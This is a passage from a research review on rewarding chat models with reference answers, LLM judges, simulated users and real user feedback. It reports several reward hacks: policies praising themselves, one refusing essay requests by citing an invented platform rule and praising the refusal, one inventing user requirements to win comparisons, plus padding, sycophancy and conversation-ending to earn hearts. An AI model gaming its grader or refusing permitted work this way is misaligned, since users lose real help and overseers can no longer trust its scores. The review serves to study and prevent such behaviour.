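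The hacks also made the replies worse. On HealthBench, the model rewarded for self-praise scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for a model trained without a planted bias and 42.8 for the model before training.

None of these runs used reference answers, though subtracting a reference's score would have left the 0.5 bonus in place.

Wang, Hao and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the point where a habit takes hold. It can read the prompts, replies and rewards, but not the clean score. The best version found the onset in all six hacked runs, and its estimates fell outside the expected range by a total of 11 steps. Monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three of the six. The agent could be useful for chat, where there is often no independent check. But the main comparison contained only hacked runs, so it doesn't show how often the agent raises false alarms.

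### Refusals that won a writing benchmark

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges that reason before scoring are harder to fool, using general instructions without reference answers. They treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained small Qwen3 judges to predict its 0-to-9 scores. They then trained three policies against the small judges with GRPO and used gpt-oss-120b to grade the results.

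Every policy trained with a judge that didn't reason ended up hacking it. Most reached the maximum score from their own judge while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed the hacking. Neither a KL penalty nor rubrics that gpt-oss-120b wrote from the instruction alone prevented it, although the rubrics brought the judge's scores closer to those of gpt-oss-120b. Using these rubrics is close to committing to criteria in advance, so the result is discouraging for that approach, at least with judges that don't reason.

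With judges that reasoned, scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, but the problem remained. The scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, yet when the researchers read the replies of a Llama 3.1 8B policy, they found them worthless. Asked for an essay on habits worth changing, the policy refused, citing a made-up platform rule against writing essays. It then marked the reply as finished and added a note praising its refusal. All 100 replies the researchers inspected followed this strategy, and gpt-oss-120b kept giving such replies high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to guard against the strategy.

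Other judges also rated the refusals highly. In the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares each reply with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Llama policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The Gemini 2.0 Flash reply serves the same role here as the reference in a comparison reward, so a judge can evidently prefer a refusal even when it sees a genuine attempt beside it. GPT-4.1 was not instructed to treat that attempt as a good reply. Such an instruction might have helped, and newer judges may be less likely to make this mistake.

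A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of rollouts, scored 90.8%. It had learned to invent requirements that its own reply met and the other reply didn't, and to add them to the user's request. GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's own. This trick relies on having another reply to compare with, so a comparison reward could also be vulnerable to it.

The small judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b on fixed replies did not predict these outcomes. A 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more than a 4-billion-parameter judge that did (0.88 against 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). The independent check also failed, because gpt-oss-120b was a language model that the policy could fool. A policy can't fool a program that compares two numbers, but no such program exists for conversation, so people have to read the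 replies.

### Facts and tastes

These audits suggest that a reference mainly protects against factual errors, because the judge can look up a date or a sum in it. The protection is strongest when the judge only has to decide whether two answers match. The remedies that worked best all narrowed the judge's task, by having it commit to a number, give only a verdict or answer a single question about meaning.

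A reference does much less to correct a judge's bias about length, formatting or tone. It gives one example of each but doesn't show how far a good reply may depart from that example. If the judge favors headings, it rates a plain reference below a rollout full of them, and a comparison reward then rewards the policy for the difference. The companion policy still learned to write overlong replies when its reward came from beating a reference, and padding raised scores under keyword counting even though the keywords came from references. Developers can add explicit limits on length or style, but each limit covers only a habit that someone has thought of.

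A consoling message contains few facts that a grader could check. Its quality depends mostly on tone, length and what it leaves unsaid, and a reference answer does the least to prevent grading errors on these qualities.

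## What developers report about references in their training pipelines

Most of the policies in these audits were small models that researchers trained to study graders. Companies that train large chat models must also choose a grader, and some describe their choice in technical reports. These reports are good evidence of common practice and occasionally of what went wrong, but not of how much a reference helps, because developers seldom train a large model both with and without references and have little reason to publish failed runs.

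Four reports describe their graders in enough detail to compare. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), ByteDance's *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) and MiniMax's *MiniMax-M1* (2025) cover models from spring 2025. The fourth is StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026).

| Report | Questions with a known answer | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3 Technical Report* | A program, or a judge that scores the reply against a reference | A scalar reward model with no reference |
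| *Seed1.5-Thinking* | A judge that answers YES or NO to whether the reply matches the reference | A judge that compares two replies |
| *MiniMax-M1* | A program, or a judge that grades agreement with the reference in five steps | A judge that compares the reply with a reference and gives −1, 0 or 1 |
| *Step 3.5 Flash* | A program, or a model that verifies the answer | A judge that estimates the chance of beating a fixed reference |

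The developers largely agree about grading questions with a known answer, but they disagree about whether to use a reference when grading chat and creative writing.

### Judges with an answer key

Alibaba's judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an older model that the developers simply prompted to score replies against a reference. In *Qwen3 Technical Report*, this model solves 18.9% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, while the finished version of the largest Qwen3 model solves 85.7% when it reasons first. A judge that much weaker than the model it grades would often be unable to tell whether an answer to a hard question was right. Krumdick and colleagues found that a correct reference helps most in such cases.

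Alibaba gives a different reason for using references. It says a judge with a reference is more flexible than a program, which may reject a correct answer because of its format. Alibaba doesn't say which of its 20 or more task types get a reference, so it isn't clear whether any of those tasks were conversational. It also doesn't say who writes the references or what range the scores have.

ByteDance had the same trouble with formats when its first judge accepted $2^{19}$ as a match for 524288 only some of the time. A later version, trained to reason before grading, was right on 99.3% of 456 human-labeled cases, compared with 82.7% for the first. ByteDance chose those cases because the first judge handled them inconsistently, so the gap would be smaller on ordinary answers.

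*Seed1.5-Thinking* reports that the reasoning also made ByteDance's judge harder to exploit, but gives no measurement of this. Huang and colleagues, however, found that small checkers were easier to fool when they reasoned. The results may differ because ByteDance trained its judge with reinforcement learning on the checking task itself, alongside mathematics problems.

ByteDance also looked for errors in the references. It had strong reasoning models answer each question several times and treated the reference as possibly wrong when the models' answers matched each other but not the reference. Human experts then checked those questions. This works because several models rarely make the same mistake on a mathematics problem. The method has no obvious counterpart for consoling messages, because several models might well produce the same cliché.

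The division between questions with known answers and other questions is older than these reports. In *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), a reward model checks free-form answers against the correct answer but grades creative writing from the question and reply alone. *Baichuan-M1* (2025), on a medical model, describes taking correct diagnoses from textbooks and case histories and, where the answer is uncertain, using a reward model trained on preferences. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), DeepSeek gave one of its judges the correct answers and got more than 90% accuracy, though the test used fixed replies.

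StepFun is unusual in publishing two small comparisons, neither of which tests grading without a reference. In the first, on an internal model, checking science and mathematics answers with a model instead of the program Math-Verify raised scores by an average of 2.0% over 450 training steps. In the second, StepFun added another model that lowered the judge's own training reward when the judge reached the right verdict by faulty reasoning. This improved the policy by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark over 200 steps. ByteDance mentions that two runs of this kind of training can differ by as much as 10 points, so gains this small would mean little if they came from single runs, although the direction of the second result was consistent across benchmarks.

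### What takes the place of an answer key

Alibaba grades Qwen's replies to open-ended requests without a reference, using a scalar reward model trained on human preferences. It says such a model can handle a broader range of queries and makes replies more engaging and helpful. Policies exploited this kind of grader in several of the experiments on length. Alibaba reports no reward hacking at this stage, but it may have prevented the problem or just not written about it.

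ByteDance's judge evaluates two replies together for tasks such as creative writing, translation and role-play, and the reward is the probability it assigns to "YES" or "NO". ByteDance doesn't say where the second reply comes from. It could be a reference prepared in advance or, as in the creative-writing experiment by Jia and colleagues, another rollout for the same prompt.

The developers report that this judge made training more stable than a conventional reward model, especially when they mixed open-ended tasks with mathematics. They suggest it produces fewer extreme scores. As with the companion model Echo-N1, some of the added stability may come from the bounded scale rather than the comparison.

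MiniMax describes its use of references for open-ended tasks in the most detail. It tried to give every creative-writing prompt and general instruction a reference, and used various models, both its own and other companies', to write the candidates. After a quality check, it chose the most suitable reference for each prompt through a Swiss-system tournament, which matches candidates with similar records. The judge then gives a rollout 1 if it is better than the reference, 0 if it is about as good and −1 if it is worse. A program separately checks explicit constraints, such as word limits.

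These prompts were a small part of the training. MiniMax used 25,000 samples for all its general tasks, including those with known answers, which was roughly 15% of its reinforcement learning data. It started with reasoning problems that a program could check and gradually mixed in the general tasks, with the stated aim of keeping the model from forgetting its reasoning skills. This also gives the policy fewer steps in which to find the judge's weaknesses.

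StepFun also compares each reply with a fixed reference, but its reward is the estimated probability that the reply wins the comparison. In its description of the reward system, StepFun doesn't say who wrote the references.

The role of human-written replies is less clear in *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Zhipu. One of its three aims for general training is "emotional intelligence", meaning empathetic replies close to natural human communication. The developers combine rules, reward models and LLM judges, and add replies by human experts as "stylistic and qualitative anchors". They describe exposing the model to these replies, which sounds more like imitation than grading. If so, Zhipu uses good human replies to show the policy how to write, and Shi and colleagues got most of the benefit of their references by using them the same way.

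### A reference the policy couldn't beat

*QUEST* (2026) gives the clearest account of a failed design. It describes training research agents, which search for information and write reports. At first, a judge scored each report 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion in a rubric, without any reference. The total was about 1 in roughly half of all cases, so it barely separated good reports from poor ones. The developers suspected that the judge was generous because it had nothing to compare the report with.

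They then had a stronger model write a report for each query and gave the policy's report 1 for beating it, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The policy lost nearly every time, so the scores collapsed toward zero and were useless both for reinforcement learning and for selecting examples to imitate. The developers kept comparing two reports but replaced the win, tie or loss score.

This is the problem of silent groups in practice. Lei and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained a model against the best available articles. MiniMax could have had it too if its tournament simply picked the strongest candidate as the reference, but the developers don't report win rates. Their reward of 0 for a comparable reply helps only if the policy sometimes matches the reference. StepFun's reward is a probability, so it should largely avoid the problem.

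When StepFun used rubrics to grade research reports, its judge could mark a criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied, but the "partially satisfied" verdicts often disagreed with what experts preferred. StepFun converted the three verdicts to two values and left the reference out. It reports that training then moved faster toward what experts wanted.

### Length, again

MiniMax reports reward hacking. Its judge favored longer outputs over shorter ones that may have been better, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Before training the policy, the developers tried to fix this by varying the length and quality of the judge's training examples, adding adversarial examples, and changing the judge's architecture. These measures often failed to prevent length bias during policy training.

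The judge in *MiniMax-M1* had either a known answer or a model-written reference for every general task, so the length problem arose in a production system even with references. The developers don't say whether it was worse on open-ended tasks, and there was no run without references for comparison, so references may still have reduced it.

MiniMax's main remedy was to monitor during training whether the policy's outputs were getting longer and raising the reward without any gain in task success or depth of reasoning. When that happened, the developers immediately recalibrated the judge. They also clipped and normalized rewards so that extreme values had less effect. MiniMax does not publish the metrics it used or how many times it recalibrated the judge. Task success is easy to measure independently of the judge for a mathematics problem, but it is less clear what the developers could have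 measured for a poem.

StepFun's judge produces a confidence score for the reply against the reference, subtracts a penalty for length, and converts the result into a probability of winning. *Step 3.5 Flash* describes this as effective at suppressing excessive length but gives no figures.

The order of those steps affects how much the penalty lowers a reply's chance of winning. Suppose the conversion is the usual sigmoid and the penalty for a long reply is 1. A reply with a score of 1.4 would have an 80% chance of winning before the penalty and 60% after. A reply with a score of 5 would go from 99.3% to 98.2%. The penalty therefore works well on replies that are close to the reference in quality but barely affects a padded reply that the judge greatly overrates. Whether this happens in practice depends on the size of the penalty and how high the scores go, and StepFun reports neither.

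A reply with an invented citation, an overconfident claim or a mix of languages scores zero, however well it compares with the reference. Polish can't make up for a zero, so this blunter rule is harder to get around, provided the faults are detected reliably.

ByteDance tried to limit the damage by dropping open-ended prompts on which the reward had already risen past a certain point when it trained an earlier model. In its experiments, training further on such prompts made the policy stop exploring too early and perform worse.

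### OpenAI's advice to its customers

OpenAI has offered reference-based grading in a service that lets customers train one of its reasoning models with their own prompts and grader. OpenAI's guide *Graders* describes exact string checks, similarity scores such as BLEU and ROUGE, and LLM judges that can read a stored reference. It recommends similarity scores for open-ended text when experts have written paragraph-length answers.

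OpenAI's *Deprecations* says that the company is closing its fine-tuning service. Organizations that had never fine-tuned a model could not start after May 7, 2026, and existing customers cannot start new jobs from January 6, 2027. The only model the service could train with graders, o4-mini, was due to shut down on October 23, 2026. In mid-2026, Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* still listed o4-mini, and GPT-5 by invitation, as models that customers could train with graders on Microsoft's platform.

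In the worked example in OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a model answers questions about a fictional company's security policy with a verdict and a short explanation. Half of the reward depends on whether the verdict exactly matches a reference verdict. For the other half, GPT-4o, which is also given the policy document, compares the explanation with a reference explanation and scores it from 0 to 1.

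The judge's prompt includes a sample grade of 0.75 for a reply that correctly states that the company follows the GDPR, the European privacy law. The reply gets 0.75 because it leaves out where customers can find the compliance documents, which the reference includes. That is probably fair for a security questionnaire, but a conversation grader built the same way would take marks off a reply for each friendly remark in the reference that the reply left out.

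OpenAI advises customers to check that a grader ranks answers in the same order as experts do. It also warns of "grader hacking" and suggests looking for models that the grader scores highly but human experts score poorly. The experiments on fixed replies suggest that this human check after training is more important than the ranking test.

That check is more necessary because the service uses the customer's own grader to choose which copies of the model to keep. During training, OpenAI saves copies and keeps the three that the grader gives the highest reward on a separate set of prompts. If the policy learns to exploit the grader's errors late in training, the copies kept will tend to be the ones that exploit them most.

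The guides also recommend smooth scores over pass or fail, because the policy can learn from gradual scores which changes helped. Contrary to this advice, MiniMax uses only three score values and StepFun uses two.

OpenAI's first condition for using the service is that the task be unambiguous. The company advises customers to revise or reframe the task if careful experts working independently don't arrive at the same answer. Two kind friends replying to "I failed my driving test again" would almost certainly give different answers, so that task would not meet the condition.

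## Why one reference fits conversation poorly

Three friends could each give a different, kind and good reply to "I failed my driving test again. I feel so stupid." Suppose the reference only offers comfort: "Oh no, I'm sorry. Failing again really stings, and it doesn't make you stupid." The table shows the share of each reply's words that also appear in the reference, which is the simplest component of BLEU. It also includes a fourth, unkind reply for contrast.

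| Kind of reply | Text | Words shared with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | "I'm so sorry. Failing twice hurts, but you're not stupid." | 40% |
| Question | "Ugh. What happened this time?" | 0% |
| Advice | "Book another test now, and spend your next lesson on whatever the examiner marked you down for." | 12% |
| Mockery | "Oh no, failing again? You really make it look stupid." | 90% |

The advice scores 12%, all of it for the words "and" and "you". The mocking reply scores much higher, and it still scores highest if the program counts two-word phrases instead of single words.

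An LLM judge would reject the mockery but could still score the question and the advice too low. Suppose it scores each reply by how close its meaning is to the reference, and gives the comforting reply 0.8 and the other two 0.2 each. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71, so the policy learns to comfort more and to ask and advise less. If the three replies are equally good, the policy should not change.

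A comparison reward doesn't require the response to resemble the reference. But if the response asks a question and the reference offers comfort, the judge has to decide which is better, and a single comforting reply gives it little help.

The best defense of using a single reference per prompt is that the unfair penalties partly cancel out over thousands of prompts if many different people write the references, because some will ask questions and some will give advice. The penalties don't cancel out if one model writes all the references and nearly always starts by comforting. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote all of Echo-N1's references. Even with varied references, a similarity reward can favor the wrong replies. In the DailyDialog experiment, it favored replies that tried to cover every possibility.

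### Overlap scores and human ratings

Researchers knew about this problem before LLM judges existed. In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) had 25 volunteers rate replies from 1 to 5, then compared the ratings with scores that measured each reply's overlap with the real one. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. On Twitter conversations, the best overlap score, a version of BLEU that counts one- and two-word phrases, had a correlation of 0.36 with the ratings, and ROUGE had a correlation of 0.12. On technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, none of the scores correlated significantly with the ratings. *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017) later found even weaker correlations for overlap scores.

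The volunteers agreed closely with each other, with a correlation of about 0.95 between two halves of the group. This is weak evidence that conversation has a clear standard of quality that overlap scores miss, because one of the five replies to each conversation was a random line from elsewhere in the data, and people easily agree that such a line is bad. They might agree much less about comfort and advice.

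Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, tested the obvious remedy. They paid people to write four more replies at each of 6,740 points in DailyDialog conversations, and scored a model's reply $y$ only against the closest reference in the set $R$:

$$\text{score}(y, R) = \max_{r \in R} d(y, r)$$

Here $d$ is any similarity score. With references for comfort, a question and advice, all three friends would get a fair score. On 500 replies that people had rated, the rank correlation between those ratings and the two-word version of BLEU rose from 0.03 with one reference to 0.21 with five. All eleven scores tested improved, and the benefit leveled off between four and eight references. But even the best score reached a correlation of only 0.28, so overlap was still a poor measure of quality with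 extra references.

Extra references also give a bad reply more chances to earn a reward. If it has a 5% chance of matching each reference closely enough to be rewarded, and the chances are independent, it has a 23% chance of matching at least one of five. A policy could also learn to imitate whichever kind of reference is easiest. In Jiang and colleagues' training experiment, using three references instead of one barely changed the final quality.

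### LLM judges and references adapted to the reply

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *RevisEval* that a poorly matched reference could mislead an LLM judge, even though such a judge can recognize a paraphrase and so should depend less on wording. They compared GPT-4's performance as a judge with and without a reference on six tasks, using a ratio that is above 1 when the reference helped.

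| Task | Similarity between replies and reference | Performance with a reference, relative to without |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 65.1 | 1.20 |
| Describing data in words | 59.1 | 0.98 |
| MT-Bench | 25.0 | 1.00 |
| Summaries | 23.5 | 1.02 |
| General instructions (AlpacaFarm) | 13.0 | 0.95 |
| Story endings | 12.9 | 0.74 |

The reference helped most on translation, where good answers resemble each other, and did the most harm on story endings, where they don't. The four tasks in between show little pattern. People wrote the story references, so poor writing by a model doesn't explain the harm. In a 2026 experiment by Kumar and colleagues on news summaries, a human reference made a judge flag many more correct sentences, which suggests that newer work hasn't eliminated the problem.

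*RevisEval* addresses this problem by writing a new reference for each reply. A language model revises the reply to fix its faults, and the judge then assesses the original using the revision as the reference. For the friend who asks what happened, the revision might be "Ugh, I'm sorry. What happened this time?" Because the revision still asks a question, the judge can identify the missing sympathy without penalizing the reply for being a different kind of response from the reference.

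When the judge has to choose between two replies, the method creates an adapted reference by revising one of them at random, with the other as guidance. GPT-4's average accuracy on three sets of pairs was 74.9% without a reference, 76.4% with its own answer as the reference and 78.1% with an adapted reference. On AlpacaFarm, using GPT-4's own answer lowered accuracy from 70.9% to 67.7%, while the adapted reference raised it to 72.9%. Three rounds of voting without a reference improved accuracy less than adaptation did on every set, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain the result.

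Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested adapted references for judging but not for training. An adapted reference also loses the main advantage of an ordinary one, that the policy had no part in writing it. If the reviser overlooks an invented fact or a page of padding, that flaw stays in the reference and can make the reply look right. The reviser can also damage a good reply. When Zhang and colleagues prepared the data for Echo-N1, they found that Gemini often made its best empathetic replies less coherent or less empathetic when it revised them, so they had it rewrite only replies with scores of 3 or below.

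Subtracting the reference's score would also become risky. That score cancels under GRPO when all the rollouts share a reference, but here each rollout has its own. Suppose a poor reply scores 3 and its revision 4, while a good reply scores 7 and its revision 9. The poor reply falls 1 point short of its revision and the good reply 2, so training would favor the poor one. A policy could then raise its reward by writing replies that the reviser can't improve much, whether or not they are good.

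### Users who want different replies

Even a large set of references wouldn't settle which reply suits a particular person. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) summarized the apparent preferences of 5,000 users from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. About 36% wanted concise replies, 50% wanted expansive ones and the rest showed no clear preference. A reference of either length would therefore be wrong for more than a third of these users.

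People agreed more about tone, with 85% preferring a formal, professional style and 5% a casual, humorous one. These figures probably reflect what they used ChatGPT for. A formal reply to the driving-test message would be odd, and someone who wants formality in a work email may not want it from a companion.

The same person can also want different things on different days. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who says they like enthusiastic replies but, under stress, would rather have calm, practical help. They argue that developers can't learn this from a questionnaire and have to infer it from the recent conversation. This is plausible, but they present it as a premise of their design, not a finding.

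One option is to write each reference for a particular user, as Gemini did for Echo-N1. Another, which Jin and colleagues tested, is to give the grader information about the user. They gave a reward model a summary of the user's past conversations and used its scores to choose pairs of replies for an online version of DPO. A judge built on OpenAI's o3 then compared the trained model's replies with ChatGPT's original ones. The model won 61.0% of comparisons on fit with the user, while a model trained on the same prompts with a reward model given no information about the user won 52.7%.

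The personalized model may also have learned to write longer responses. Its raw win rate on AlpacaEval was 83.4%, compared with 73.3% for the other model, but the gap fell to under one point after correcting for length. A summary of the user makes the target more specific but doesn't remove the reward model's biases.

Pleasing each user is also risky because some people like flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found positive feelings about flattery in about 10% of the discussions it examined. A grader that adapts fully to such users would reward a policy for telling them that the examiner was wrong.

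### After the first turn

A live conversation soon departs from the one the references were written for. Suppose the policy asks, "What happened this time?" and the user answers, "I stalled at a roundabout and panicked." If the reference writer assumed the assistant would begin by comforting the user, the next reference might be "You're welcome. Be kind to yourself tonight," which no longer fits the conversation.

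In most long conversations, many of the user's later messages would have been different if the assistant had answered differently. In WildChat, Jin and colleagues found that 83% of user messages after the fifth turn were further attempts at the same request with some feedback on the assistant's answer.

Training on one turn at a time avoids the mismatch, because every reference then fits its fixed history. But the policy never has to respond to the consequences of its own earlier replies. A fixed history also contains many cues about how to reply. Zhang and colleagues noticed in their evaluations that models used these cues to write in a similar style, so they added a test with live simulated conversations.

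Grading one turn at a time is especially hard on questions, whose benefit usually comes later. *UserRL* (2025) describes a remedy called reward-to-go, which credits a reply with the rewards of later turns as well as its own:

$$R_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k$$

In this formula, $r_k$ is the reward at turn $k$, $T$ is the last turn and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose comforting the user earns a reward of 2 immediately and nothing afterward, while asking what happened earns 0 immediately but leads to advice that earns 3 on the next turn. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the total discounted reward is 2.7 for asking and 2 for comforting, but a grader that scores only the first turn would rate comforting higher.

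A strong model could write new references during each live conversation, but this would be expensive. Eight conversations of ten turns that start from the same message would need 73 references, one for the shared first turn and one for each of the 72 later turns. The judge would still grade each reply without knowing how it affects the rest of the conversation.

### When the policy outgrows the reference

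A comparison reward lets a policy improve beyond its references, but it becomes less informative as the policy gets better. The policy's occasional losses to the references become less trustworthy, and once every rollout wins, GRPO has no reward differences to learn from.

Suppose the judge gives the wrong verdict 5% of the time, at random. If half of the rollouts are truly better than the reference, 5% of the recorded losses are mistakes. That share rises to 50% when 95% of the rollouts are truly better, and to 84% when 99% are. GRPO also gives a rare loss a large weight. In a group of eight with one loss, the loser gets an advantage of −2.65 and each winner gets 0.38, so the advantage with the largest magnitude may come from a judging error.

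This happens sooner with a less accurate judge. If the judge is wrong 20% of the time, half of the losses are mistakes once 80% of the rollouts are truly better than the reference. Real judges also make systematic errors. If a judge favors long replies, most of its false losses will go to short ones, and the policy will learn to avoid them.

Before training, Zhang and colleagues discarded prompts on which the policy already beat the reference, which delays the problem. Lei and colleagues got a small gain from switching to stronger references during training, an approach that should work for longer.

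This remedy relies on the judge to determine when the policy has improved. If the judge wrongly prefers a padded reply, training still moves to a stronger reference, which further strengthens the incentive to pad.

### Length, blandness and sameness

Grading against a reference can also reward features that have nothing to do with quality. Liu and colleagues split 100 replies to Twitter conversations into those within about six words of the real reply's length and those further from it. The average one-word BLEU score was 0.17 for the closer group and 0.10 for the other, but people rated the two groups almost the same, at 2.66 and 2.57 out of 5. Training a policy on that score would strongly reward it for copying the reference's length.

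Grading against references teaches the policy to match their length and tone. This can be useful, since a short reference discourages padding. But if a chatbot wrote the references, the policy also learns the chatbot's usual formality.

Scoring can make a model's replies bland even when the references are lively. A generic reply resembles many possible references a little, whereas a specific one resembles a few closely and the rest hardly at all. In an experiment by Gupta and colleagues, the two-word BLEU score rated replies from three simple dialogue models above human replies when it used one reference, but put the human replies first by a wide margin when it used several.

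It is harder to show that training against references makes a policy's replies more alike. Jiang and colleagues found no loss of variety, but they measured variety with Self-BLEU, which compares only wording. When Gupta and colleagues had people judge how much sets of replies differed in meaning, Self-BLEU's rank correlation with those judgments was slightly negative (−0.15 for the two-word version).

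A measure based on several references did better, with a correlation of 0.21. It scores each reference by its similarity to the model's closest reply, then averages the scores. If the references offer comfort, ask a question and give advice, a policy that comforts the user in five wordings covers only one of them, though Self-BLEU would count the wordings as variety. The experiment used small models from before 2019, but it is a reason to treat the reassuring Self-BLEU result as weak evidence.

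Policies trained without references can lose variety too. *RLVER*, in which Tencent researchers trained a model with simulated users, reports that policies which replied without reasoning first tended to settle on safe phrases such as "I'm here for you". A comforting reference may make that outcome more likely.

### Rewards from simulated users

A simulated user solves several of these problems because it responds to what the policy wrote. In *RLVER*, a language model plays a person with a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each of the policy's replies, it updates the person's emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, and writes their next message. The policy's reward is the final score divided by 100, so a question can raise the reward by improving later replies. Different simulated people can also want different things.

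DeepSeek-V3 simulated the user in both training and testing, so the policy's large gain on the benchmark may partly reflect that model's preferences. Longer replies don't seem to explain the gain. The best policy's replies were at first shorter than those of a version trained without a reasoning step, and they grew longer only after its scores had risen.

The choice of simulator had a large effect. With a more reserved simulated user, which accepted 33% of the policy's strategies instead of 52%, the same training reached a benchmark score of 66.4 instead of 79.2. That policy also scored lower than the original when both faced the more reserved user, at 44.7 against 59.6. The researchers suggest that a demanding user gives a weak policy too little feedback to learn from.

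*RLVER* also tracked what kinds of support the policies gave. Praise and deeper empathy became much more common, while advice remained rare, though one policy's advice went from lowering the user's mood to raising it. In the driving-test example, this reward would probably favor comfort, as a comforting reference does. That may be right for most upset people, but the same preference would appear if the simulator were easy to please with praise. The researchers call the emotion score "verifiable", but a language model produces it, and no one can check it as they would check a sum.

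Simulators can also fail to expose an assistant's faults. *FIGS* (2026), a multi-turn sycophancy test, used different models to simulate the user. The measured rate of sycophancy hardly changed, but on a second measure the assistants failed much more often with stronger simulators. The weaker simulator asked tidier, more analytical questions, which were easier to handle. Training a policy only with that simulator would have done little to correct those failures.

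### Rewards from real users

Training on real users' reactions avoids the problem of an unrealistic simulator, but a policy can exploit those reactions too. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether users of Meta's chatbot would give a reply a "Love" reaction (a heart emoji). The model looked excellent beforehand, as its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of Love reactions across ten earlier versions of the chatbot.

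They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with this reward at two strengths, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested the resulting models on live users.

| Weight on the Love reward | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the policy learned to end conversations. At worst, it said goodbye after every message. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example with an unhappy user, the reward model gave a higher score to a reply that dropped the closing "What's on your mind?" and offered a list of resources. The friend who asks what happened would also score poorly under this reward.

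The length of replies hardly changed, because Han and colleagues had checked beforehand that the reward model didn't depend on it. This controlled the most familiar reward hack, but a different one appeared. Reactions were also rare, so a 28% increase only raised the rate from about 0.10% of messages to 0.13%.

Approval can also reward agreement. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes how reward models learn to favor replies that mirror the user's opinions, and how policies then amplify this tendency. *Position* (2026) adds that a model rewarded for affirming people can come to confuse supporting them with endorsing their beliefs. If the user blames the examiner, agreeing may earn a heart but leave the user no better prepared for the next test. A fixed reference has an advantage here because its writer doesn't need the user's approval.

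A user's next message can be more informative than an emoji. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses that message to give the previous reply a simple score, counting words such as "thanks" in its favor and "redo" against it. The system uses the score to update its record of the user's preferences. As a training reward, the same score would encourage the policy to seek thanks and end the conversation. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) instead combined simulated users' reactions with a check on whether the agent had completed its task. The average result improved, mostly in telecom support, where reactions were informative, but some other areas got worse. No such task check exists for a conversation meant to console someone.

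When a user responded to a reply by complaining or asking for a change, Jin and colleagues had a model rewrite the reply accordingly, then used DPO to train the policy to prefer the rewrite to the original. The rewrite works much like a reference suited to that user, conversation and reply. In comparisons with ChatGPT's replies, the policy's overall win rate rose from 32.5% to 52.0%. It reached 46.3% when the rewrites were made without the user's feedback, so most of the gain didn't depend on what the user had said.

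Jin and colleagues also replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones by Llama 3.1 8B but kept the users' messages, including their feedback on ChatGPT. A complaint about ChatGPT's answer may not apply to Llama's, which is the multi-turn mismatch again. A live system could avoid this by learning from complaints about its own replies.

Many of the messages were also unhelpful, harmful or inconsistent with what the user had asked for earlier. Training on the rewrites improved the win rate by 23.4 points with quality filtering, but by only 2.5 points without it. The filter relied on reward models, so this way of learning from users still depends on a grader that may have the usual biases.
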